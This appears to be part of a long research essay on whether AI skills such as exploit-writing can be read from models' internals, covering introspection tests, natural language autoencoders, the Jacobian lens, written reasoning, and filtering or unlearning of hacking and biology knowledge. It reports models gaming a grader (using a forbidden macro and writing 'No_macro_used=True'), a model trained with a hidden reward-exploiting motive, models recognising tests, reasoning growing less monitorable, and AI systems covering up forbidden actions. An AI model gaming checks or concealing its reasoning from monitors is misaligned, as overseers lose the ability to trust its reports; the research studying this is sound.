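Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never reported an injected thought. Injection did not make the models say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just becoming more agreeable.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of that word into its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, but a model can draw on its internal state and still give a false explanation of its behaviour.

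In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern of moderate detection with no false alarms, and traced most of the ability to the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It is less clear what the models detect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large models with public weights. Those models could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

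A model that detects something strange might not be introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition that left the activations alone and stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's result, but they often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When given the choices "manipulated text", "manipulated thoughts" and "neither", they still could not reliably tell the first two apart. The researchers could not run this test on Claude, which may do better.

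Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models predicted how strongly they would stick to a remembered fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B had put 46% of cases in the correct one of three groups. A simple classifier that saw only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50% right. A model could therefore have done as well by guessing from the names, without using any information that only it had.

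The largest test found no ability in models to tell whether their computation had been changed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) gave questions from 12 standard benchmarks to eight open-weight models from seven families, each with at most 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the activations at layer 16 in some runs and changed nothing in matching sham runs. In both kinds of run, Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had been changed.

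The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model's report points more strongly to a change in an altered run than in a sham run, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Two of the eight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, together scored 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of runs. A separate set of 508 pairs from all eight models also showed no advantage, but with much more uncertainty. Many models gave nearly the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 7B always said that nothing had changed, while Mistral 7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 89% of sham runs.

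The activations did contain the information. Ferrara trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate altered runs from sham ones. On runs not used in training, it was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. When it read layers closer to the output, it made no errors on 48 test cases. Qwen's stated confidence also carried some information, since its average confidence that nothing had changed fell from 0.86 in sham runs to 0.62 in altered ones.

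Ferrara then trained a copy of Qwen further on 400 examples of one kind of change and 400 shams. The copy then classified 100 new changes and 100 new shams without a mistake, which shows that the test was sensitive enough to detect a correct report.

These results conflict with Lindsey's less than they appear to. Lindsey mostly injected meaningful concepts into much more capable models, and even Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, at a higher strength. Ferrara's alterations did not correspond to any concept, and ordinary training would not prepare a model to report them. A model that fails to notice a strange disturbance might also still be able to describe a familiar method. The gap between the probe and the model's answers is still relevant to skills, because it shows that reading a model's activations can reveal something that asking the model does not.

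### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't describe their methods accurately by default, perhaps they can learn to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model to predict the results of interpretability experiments on the original. In one task, they replaced some of the original's activations on the prompt "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the copy had to predict whether the answer would change and to what. In another, the original answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the copy had to predict how its answer would change without the hint.

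| Who predicts the behaviour of Qwen3 8B | Effect of replaced activations | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were exactly right. Most of the improvement came from training, since Llama also learned much about Qwen. But Qwen did better than Llama at predicting Qwen, by 10 percentage points on one task and 25 on the other, which suggests that a model has some useful access to its own workings. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B also did at least as well as even the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and usually better, at saying what activates a given feature of the 8B model.

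Other training experiments suggest the same thing. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name injected concepts it had not met in training. Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues summarise, trained models to make choices by giving random weights to different considerations, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Lindsey mentions similar evidence that models can identify tendencies they learned in training. Plunkett's result comes closest to a model describing how it does something, but a list of weights is a very simple method. Plunkett's team also acknowledges that the models may have stored a description of the method during training and may not observe themselves using it.

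Li and colleagues could train a model to give accurate explanations only because they already had the right answers from other methods. Nobody has the right answers for how a model writes an exploit. A copy of the model trained on simpler questions might also explain this accurately, but researchers would have no independent way to check.

### From sums to exploits

A two-digit sum is about the easiest case for this research because it takes one step, has one right answer, and can be done in several ways people already know, so researchers can recognise the parts. Even with short prompts, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of those they tried, and their published examples are the successes.

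Researchers can still follow how a model does some harder tasks when the steps are facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku first activates features for Texas. When the team replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In a medical example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt never named it. When the team suppressed them, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead of her vision, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A log could record all of this, but the team had chosen a textbook case of preeclampsia. With a man whose symptoms suggested heart disease, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

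Each graph explains the choice of a single word or part of a word, but an exploit may take thousands of words of code and many attempts. The method also leaves out much of the skill of finding flaws. It records what information the attention heads moved but not why they moved it, so it could not explain why a model attended to one line of a program and not the next. The team found the features that add 36 to 1959, but left it to future work to explain how the model detects that a citation calls for addition. Weatherson's Bob failed at this step, because he knew the trick but never thought of using it.

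The small tasks show that a model can have a reliable method and give a false account of it, and that one component can serve very different tasks, but they don't show how much of a large skill works this way. Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its later explanation has no written record to rely on. A model building an exploit produces code, test results and usually some written reasoning as it goes, and can reread all of it. Its account of the main stages could be much more accurate than Haiku's account of addition, even if it can't say how it picked the line of code to attack.

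## Tools that put a model's internal states into words, and what they leave out

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that comes closer than any earlier one to Chalmers's thought log (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The tool, called a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation (here, the whole list of numbers a model computes at one word in one layer) into a few lines of English. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In this one the code is ordinary English, so a person can read it.

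### A round trip through English

Nobody knows in advance what a given activation means, so the team had no correct descriptions to train on. Instead they trained two copies of the model to pass activations to each other in words:

1. They run text through the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation h at one word in one layer.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in the slot where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, along with a request to describe it. It writes a description z of four or five short passages.
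3. A third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z without access to h and outputs an estimate, ĥ.
4. The verbalizer earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². To calculate this, the researchers subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences, add them up and put a minus sign in front. A perfect reconstruction earns zero and anything worse earns less.
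5. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that earn a high reward, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

This reward does not require z to be true, or even readable. When the team started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. In some early runs the text ended up garbled, yet the reconstructor could recover more and more of the activation from it. So the team first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for straying from the style it had learned.

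To check for a private code between the two copies, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### How much of the activation survives

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

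E means the average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, and the finished autoencoders reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

A small example shows why this number says little about what a description omits. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that vary independently. The first is 3 when the model is reading the code of a web server and −3 when it is reading the code of an image viewer. The second is either 2 or −2. If all these values are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0), and every activation is at a squared distance of 3² + 2² = 13 from it. Now suppose the description mentions the type of program and omits the second number. The reconstructor's best guess for that number is 0, which gives a squared error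 of 2² = 4 every time:

FVE = 1 − 4/13 ≈ 0.69

Whether the omission matters depends on what the second number records. A model writing an exploit could probably do without it if it records whether the current line is in the first or second half of the file, but the exploit depends on it if it records whether the line copies input into memory without checking the length. The score is 0.69 in both cases. Even a higher score wouldn't show that the omission is harmless. If the second number were 0.5 or −0.5, leaving it out would give a score of 0.97, but a later layer could multiply that small number by a large weight.

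Each autoencoder also reads only one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. If the model computes an intermediate step in earlier layers and has finished using it before that layer, the description may omit it.

### Suspicions, motives and a rigged calculator

The best-known results concern whether models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, covers a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. Claude never mentioned being tested, but the descriptions of its internal states contained signs that it recognised the test in 16% of cases. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

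For these figures, the researchers sampled descriptions at 50 random places in each response and counted the response if at least one description mentioned a test. Sampling more places would have raised the percentages, so they are useful for comparing situations but don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. The comparisons came out as one would expect. For example, when the researchers made test questions more realistic, mentions of a test became less common or stayed at the same level.

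The second main result comes from an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and it had dozens of odd habits as a result, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the one motive behind them. With the new tool, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found, but it helped them connect a habit to the motive. The choice of layer mattered a lot, since explanations from an autoencoder at a later layer often included particular biases but not the scoring programs the model was exploiting.

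A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a belief, and its desire to please a scoring program is a motive. The paper's other cases are similar. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The tool also revealed a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit".

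Of the cases, an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 comes closest to a skill. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. They did not show how it had calculated that answer. The team checked this account with an attribution graph, the kind of diagram that revealed how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found features for "ends in 91" already active on the original problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their description tool cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model carries out.

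A verbalizer could still describe part of a skill if the model represented it at the place the verbalizer reads. A description such as "this function never checks the length of its input" would be valuable to a security team, but the tool is least reliable on specific claims. Given a text about Korean royal records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Researchers found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring words. A general theme is enough to tell whether a model suspects a test, but most of the content of an exploit is in its details.

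The computation required is another obstacle. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it reads, and the team found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An AI agent looking for a flaw in a large program can easily read and write more than that.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reward favours descriptions that pick out a state, whether or not they are right about what it does. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also claims that the model is using the state to make bad news gentler. The reconstructor may need only the list to find the right activation, in which case deleting the claim would not change the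 score. A false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to the same activation.

This matters more for skills than for most other things, because a record of how a model does something has to be right about what each state contributes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked which claims the reconstructor relies on by deleting them one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But all of these claims were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it.

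The paper's interventions offer a better reply. The researchers edited a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to change the model's activation:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. For the verse about the rabbit, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, perhaps only because the edit had made those words more likely. That explanation fits a second experiment less well. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after telling it, in a line of code, that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.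 This effect was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour even without any intervention, and the behaviour did not seem to occur in the public version.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word merely selects a different state, and that researchers learn about that state's role from the model's behaviour after the change, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the change may work like a new instruction in the prompt, so the state need not be a belief about rewards. They are right about the score, but the experiments are still good evidence that these two descriptions captured something the model was using, whatever it should be called. However, a researcher has to run such an experiment for each claim and know beforehand what should happen if the claim is true. That is easy for a claim about a rhyme, but for a claim about how a model searches a program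 for flaws, it may be hard to say what the model should do after the description is edited.

Šekrst and Geld also point out that there is no independent check on the tool where it would be most useful, because nobody can directly observe whether a model has a secret goal. Skills are easier to check, because a tester can run an exploit to see whether it works, though the tool's description of the model's method could still be wrong.

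### Features and attention

The sparse autoencoder is an older tool, and it found the sycophancy feature that Chalmers discusses. It too rebuilds an activation, but as a weighted sum:

h ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, or feature, that the autoencoder learned in training, and only a few of the weights w are above zero at any time. A person or another model then has to name each feature. Researchers often test a name by using it to predict where the feature will be active, but a name can pass this test even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside the feature.

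Sparse autoencoders do only simple arithmetic on an activation, so they are less able to add information that isn't there than a verbalizer, which is a complete language model. But they can miss concepts that are rare in their training text. In the auditing game, one had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring programs. They also output only a list of concepts, which doesn't show how the concepts combine into a belief or a method.

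Attribution graphs come closer to recording a method, because they connect features into a chain of steps. But they don't explain why attention heads move the information they do, and in some tasks that is what needs explaining. In one such case, reported in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, it got only 48.1% right, about what guessing would give.

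The cause was in the attention heads. A head draws more from an earlier word when the current word's "query" closely matches the earlier word's "key", both of which are lists of numbers. Features for harm in the keys combined with a refusal feature in the query to turn attention away from the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed that one feature, accuracy went back up to 93%. A graph that didn't explain where the heads attend would have left this out. A tester who saw only the 48.1% accuracy might have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

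### The Jacobian lens

A method from July 2026 gives the most direct evidence that models use information they are not in a position to report. It is called the Jacobian lens, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find out which words an activation disposes the model to say, either at once or later on. For each layer ℓ they calculate

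J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ would change the last layer's activations at that word and later ones. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts to get J_ℓ, which reflects an activation's general effect rather than its effect in one text. They multiply an activation by J_ℓ and convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, the way the model does after its last layer. The words with the highest scores are the lens's readout.

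For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens can read only a small part of an activation, about 25 word directions at a time and never more than 10% of the variance, but that part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the model's activation pattern for a concept, such as a sport it had chosen, into the part the lens can read, which was 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped the readable part for that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials.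 When they swapped the rest instead, at equal strength, it did so in only 5%. So in practice, as in the two-number example, a description could account for most of an activation and still omit the part that determines the answer.

What the remaining 90% or more does is the important question for skills. In one experiment the model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length, and the researchers varied what they asked it to do. They then replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties wherever the lens could read one:

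| Task | Numbers in the readout | Normal result | Result after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage with matching line breaks | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
| Give the number of characters in a line | At 20 places | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 places | F | S |

The model needs the line length for all three tasks, but when it is only writing, the length does not appear in the readout, and altering the part that the lens reads has no effect. Ginet similarly used his knowledge of the doorknob without contemplating it. A log of the words the model was ready to say would have omitted the length. Asking for the length makes it appear in the readout, but does not reveal how the model decides where to break the line.

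A correct log entry may also have nothing to do with how the model performs its current task. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

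The researchers tested which abilities depend on the part the lens reads by removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at translation, summaries, sonnets and problems that take several steps of reasoning, and fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

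This is fairly good news for monitoring exploit-writing, which also takes several steps and has to be adapted to each program. In one example, the readout showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading. But Gurnee and colleagues can't predict whether a new task will depend on this part of the activation. They warn that a misaligned behaviour could bypass the lens if training had reinforced it enough. The same may be true of abilities, so if a company trains a model on thousands of break-ins, the lens might no longer be able to read steps that it can read now.

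The readout is also a set of separate words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in it without showing how the model relates them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which divides activations into groups and calculates a separate J for each group before combining them. It finds intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably, but it still produces words, so it doesn't help with steps that the model doesn't represent in a form close to words.

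### The reasoning that models write down

People already use one such log, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, often called its chain of thought. It consists of sentences, as most of a thought log would, and anyone can read it without special tools. But it has the same weakness that Šekrst and Geld find in the descriptions. Training mostly rewards the model for the right answer, whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached it. They cite experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. In other experiments, models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

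While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, despite instructions not to. It also added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead whatever would grade the work, but it wrote nothing that revealed this.

Written reasoning has an advantage for long tasks because models often need it. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing the next word. To take more steps, it must write down intermediate results and read them back. The experiment with removed word directions supports this, because the model's mathematics suffered much less when it could write out its working. A model that builds an exploit over several hours will therefore write down much of its method, at least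 the part it could not work out internally.

Models are writing out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that someone reading it is less likely to catch a problem. Neither finding is specifically about exploits. But if a newer model can do in its activations what an older one had to write out, its transcript will contain less of the method even though the model is more skilled. Someone who judged the two models by the expertise in their written reasoning could wrongly conclude that the older one was more skilled.

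### Anthropic changes its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. That would have included the mechanisms behind a model's skills. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

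Lindsey gives three reasons for using tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. They are working better than attempts to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. Written reasoning is becoming a less useful source of information, so reading activations directly is more urgent. Investigators also want to know what Claude and other systems were "thinking" when they attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

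The change makes sense if the aim is to catch misbehaviour, because evidence of a motive is often enough for that. It also means that fully explaining how models do things is no longer the main goal of two of the leading groups in the field. Evidence about what a model can do will have to come mostly from other kinds of experiment.

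## Experiments that remove or add knowledge and measure the change in ability

Researchers can change what a model knows and then measure what it can do. If an ability consists of knowing certain facts, a model that never learned them should lack the ability, and a model given them should gain it.

Removing facts from a model and testing whether it keeps an ability would not be enough to show whether the ability consists of those facts. The model could fail because it has lost something the ability depends on but doesn't consist of. If it succeeds, the researchers may have left some of the facts in, or the model may have worked them out again.

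### Filtering biology out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept topics relevant to biological weapons out of models' training from the start. They used a language model to collect technical terms from thousands of papers on these topics. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

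Their test used four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but overlaps with weapons work. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, so the team made two harder versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second never presented the options together, and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

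| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

On the second version, the filtered model scored no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing, while its general abilities hardly changed. On multiple choice it still beat chance, perhaps by using patterns in the options. A failed experiment supports this explanation. The team rewrote the biology papers to contain false information and trained models on them, expecting scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit the format of the test, so even a test of facts can partly measure skill at taking tests.

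O'Brien and colleagues also tried supplying the missing facts. They had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to find and use them in a text. The team points out that a person who can find the right text for a model could also just read it, which limits how much the model adds.

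In this test, the ability appeared and disappeared with the facts, as intellectualists would expect. But that result was almost inevitable, because the ability tested was answering questions about facts. The test didn't measure whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work, where a correct answer may still leave out what a novice needs.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

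A case from October 2026 comes closer to testing a skill. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

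In the test, as *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes it, the model had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Moonshot had noticed that this ability rose steadily during training, and traced the rise to security content in the general training text and to security tasks among those the model practised for rewards. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

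The cuts took back 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement over K3, or about a sixth. That comparison understates the loss, because there is little room for improvement near 100%. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The formula for ability from psychometrics allows for this. If all the tasks are equally difficult, rearranging it gives

a(θ − b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of tasks solved. This comes to −0.69 for K3, 1.45 for the released model and 2.25 for the version without cuts. On this scale the cuts took back 0.80 of a gain of 2.94, or 27%. By either measure, most of the improvement survived.

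Writing exploits seems to draw mainly on general programming skill, whereas answering the biology questions seems to draw on specific facts. Someone looking for a flaw has to read code closely, work out what it will do with odd input, and write and correct a program until it works, as ordinary programmers do. Training material on exploits is also hard to separate from material on ordinary programming, since a lesson in fixing memory errors also teaches where to find them.

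But the two experiments differ in other ways that could explain the results. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3 and removed material from later training, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking was presumably still in the weights. K3.1 Pro is also several hundred times larger than the biology models, and a more capable model can work out more of what it hasn't read.

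The tests also differ, and this may matter most. Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint, which makes it more like the biology test with the summary in the prompt, where the filtered models did well. A closed-book quiz on facts about hacking might have shown a much larger drop for K3.1 Pro. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a model from scratch without security text and test it both on facts about hacking and on writing exploits. If it scored at chance on the facts but still wrote working exploits, the case for general programming skill would be much stronger.

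Kimi K3 is evidence that programming skill is not enough to write exploits, because it matched leading models on standard tests but did badly on exploits. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark in which a model must turn a known flaw into a complete exploit. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. A possible explanation, from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that K3 learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude, which has filters that block advanced hacking requests. K3 would then have seen many examples of good programming but few of exploits.

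If that is right, a model can program well and still lack something that exploits require. K3.1 Pro then gained most of what K3 lacked, at least on Moonshot's test, from further training that Moonshot had tried to clear of security material. The missing part may therefore have been more the ability to keep testing and correcting a long piece of work, which ordinary programming tasks also train, than facts about attacks. Alternatively, the filter may have missed a good deal of security material.

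### Deleting knowledge from the weights

Researchers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. One leading method in 2024 was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to those it used to produce, while activations for harmless text stay the same. When O'Brien and colleagues compared it with filtering, it lowered scores on the biology questions about as much. Unlike filtering, it also made the models fail when the prompt contained the answer.

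Further training on general text that contained nothing about weapons quickly brought the biology scores back up. Earlier studies had also found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could undo unlearning. The filtered models didn't recover when trained on general text, and they still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers. But filtering also failed when the researchers both trained the models on these papers and put the answers in the prompt.

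If a model regains its knowledge of a subject by training on something else, that knowledge must still have been in its weights. A model can therefore fail questions about a subject while keeping most of what it learned. How fast a model relearns an ability is better evidence of whether the ability was gone than a low score is. So 81% may not be the limit for someone who downloads K3.1 Pro's weights and trains the model further on security text.

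Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to delete memorised text from a model without specifying which passages to delete. Their method relies on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The loss is sharply curved in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes it rise steeply. For a passage the model has memorised, a small change in certain directions makes the model recite it wrongly, so the loss is sharply curved in those directions, which differ from passage to passage.

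Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. For each one, the loss has a curvature of 100 in a direction that matters to no other passage. Another direction helps with all the passages and has a curvature of 1 for each. Averaged over the 1,000 passages, each direction that serves a single passage has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the shared direction still has 1. So researchers who average over enough text can find the parts of the model that serve memorised passages by looking for the directions with the lowest curvature.

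Merullo and colleagues applied this idea to OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each table of weights W that they wanted to edit, they recorded the activations a going in and the gradients g coming out, which measure how the loss would respond to a change in the output.
2. They averaged these into two tables, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].
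3. They found the main directions of each table, v_j for A and u_i for G, with strengths μ_j and λ_i. They could then write W as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

4. They estimated the curvature of each part as λ_i μ_j. They kept the most curved parts, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

They made this edit in the MLPs of three layers and compared the model's scores with those of the original:

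| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |

The two rows on factual questions agree with the biology experiment, since in both cases models lost facts but could still use a source. The arithmetic result is more surprising. Ryle would have called the ability to add numbers knowing how, yet the edit damaged this ability more than it damaged the recall of facts. The pattern of damage therefore does not match the distinction between knowing that and knowing how.

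In one problem, the models had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The original and the edited model wrote the same reasoning, word for word, as far as 20 + 80 + 160, so nobody could have told from that reasoning which model was able to add. The original then gave the correct total of 260, and the edited model gave 220.

One explanation is that the model does arithmetic with memorised items, like the feature for "6 plus 9" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Merullo and colleagues can't rule out that arithmetic instead depends on precise mechanisms that the model needs for few texts, such as the dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. The edit would also damage those, because it removes whatever the model seldom uses. Similarly, accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on less common ones, such as who runs which company, fell by 78%.

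These results don't settle how the edit would affect a model's ability to write exploits. The edited model did as well as before on computer science questions (26.3%, compared with 26.1%), but answering such questions is not programming. Exploits often depend on exact numbers, such as positions in memory. An edit like this might leave a model able to plan and correctly describe an attack, but unable to get the numbers right.

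### Which training documents an ability comes from

Filtering has worked less well on some other targets. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two teams that removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, which sometimes made their models easier to misuse. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. Writing exploits doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it requires precision, but much of what a model must learn to do it may be spread across many documents.

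Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each document in a sample of the training text had contributed to each of a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type. These documents seldom contained the answers, but they often demonstrated a method in formulas or code.

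These are estimates, since the team did not retrain the model without each document, but they fit the filtering results well. A filter can remove a fact by removing the few documents that state it. If writing exploits is like solving the mathematical problems, it draws on a large amount of ordinary code, and a filter that removed all of that code would leave a model that couldn't program.

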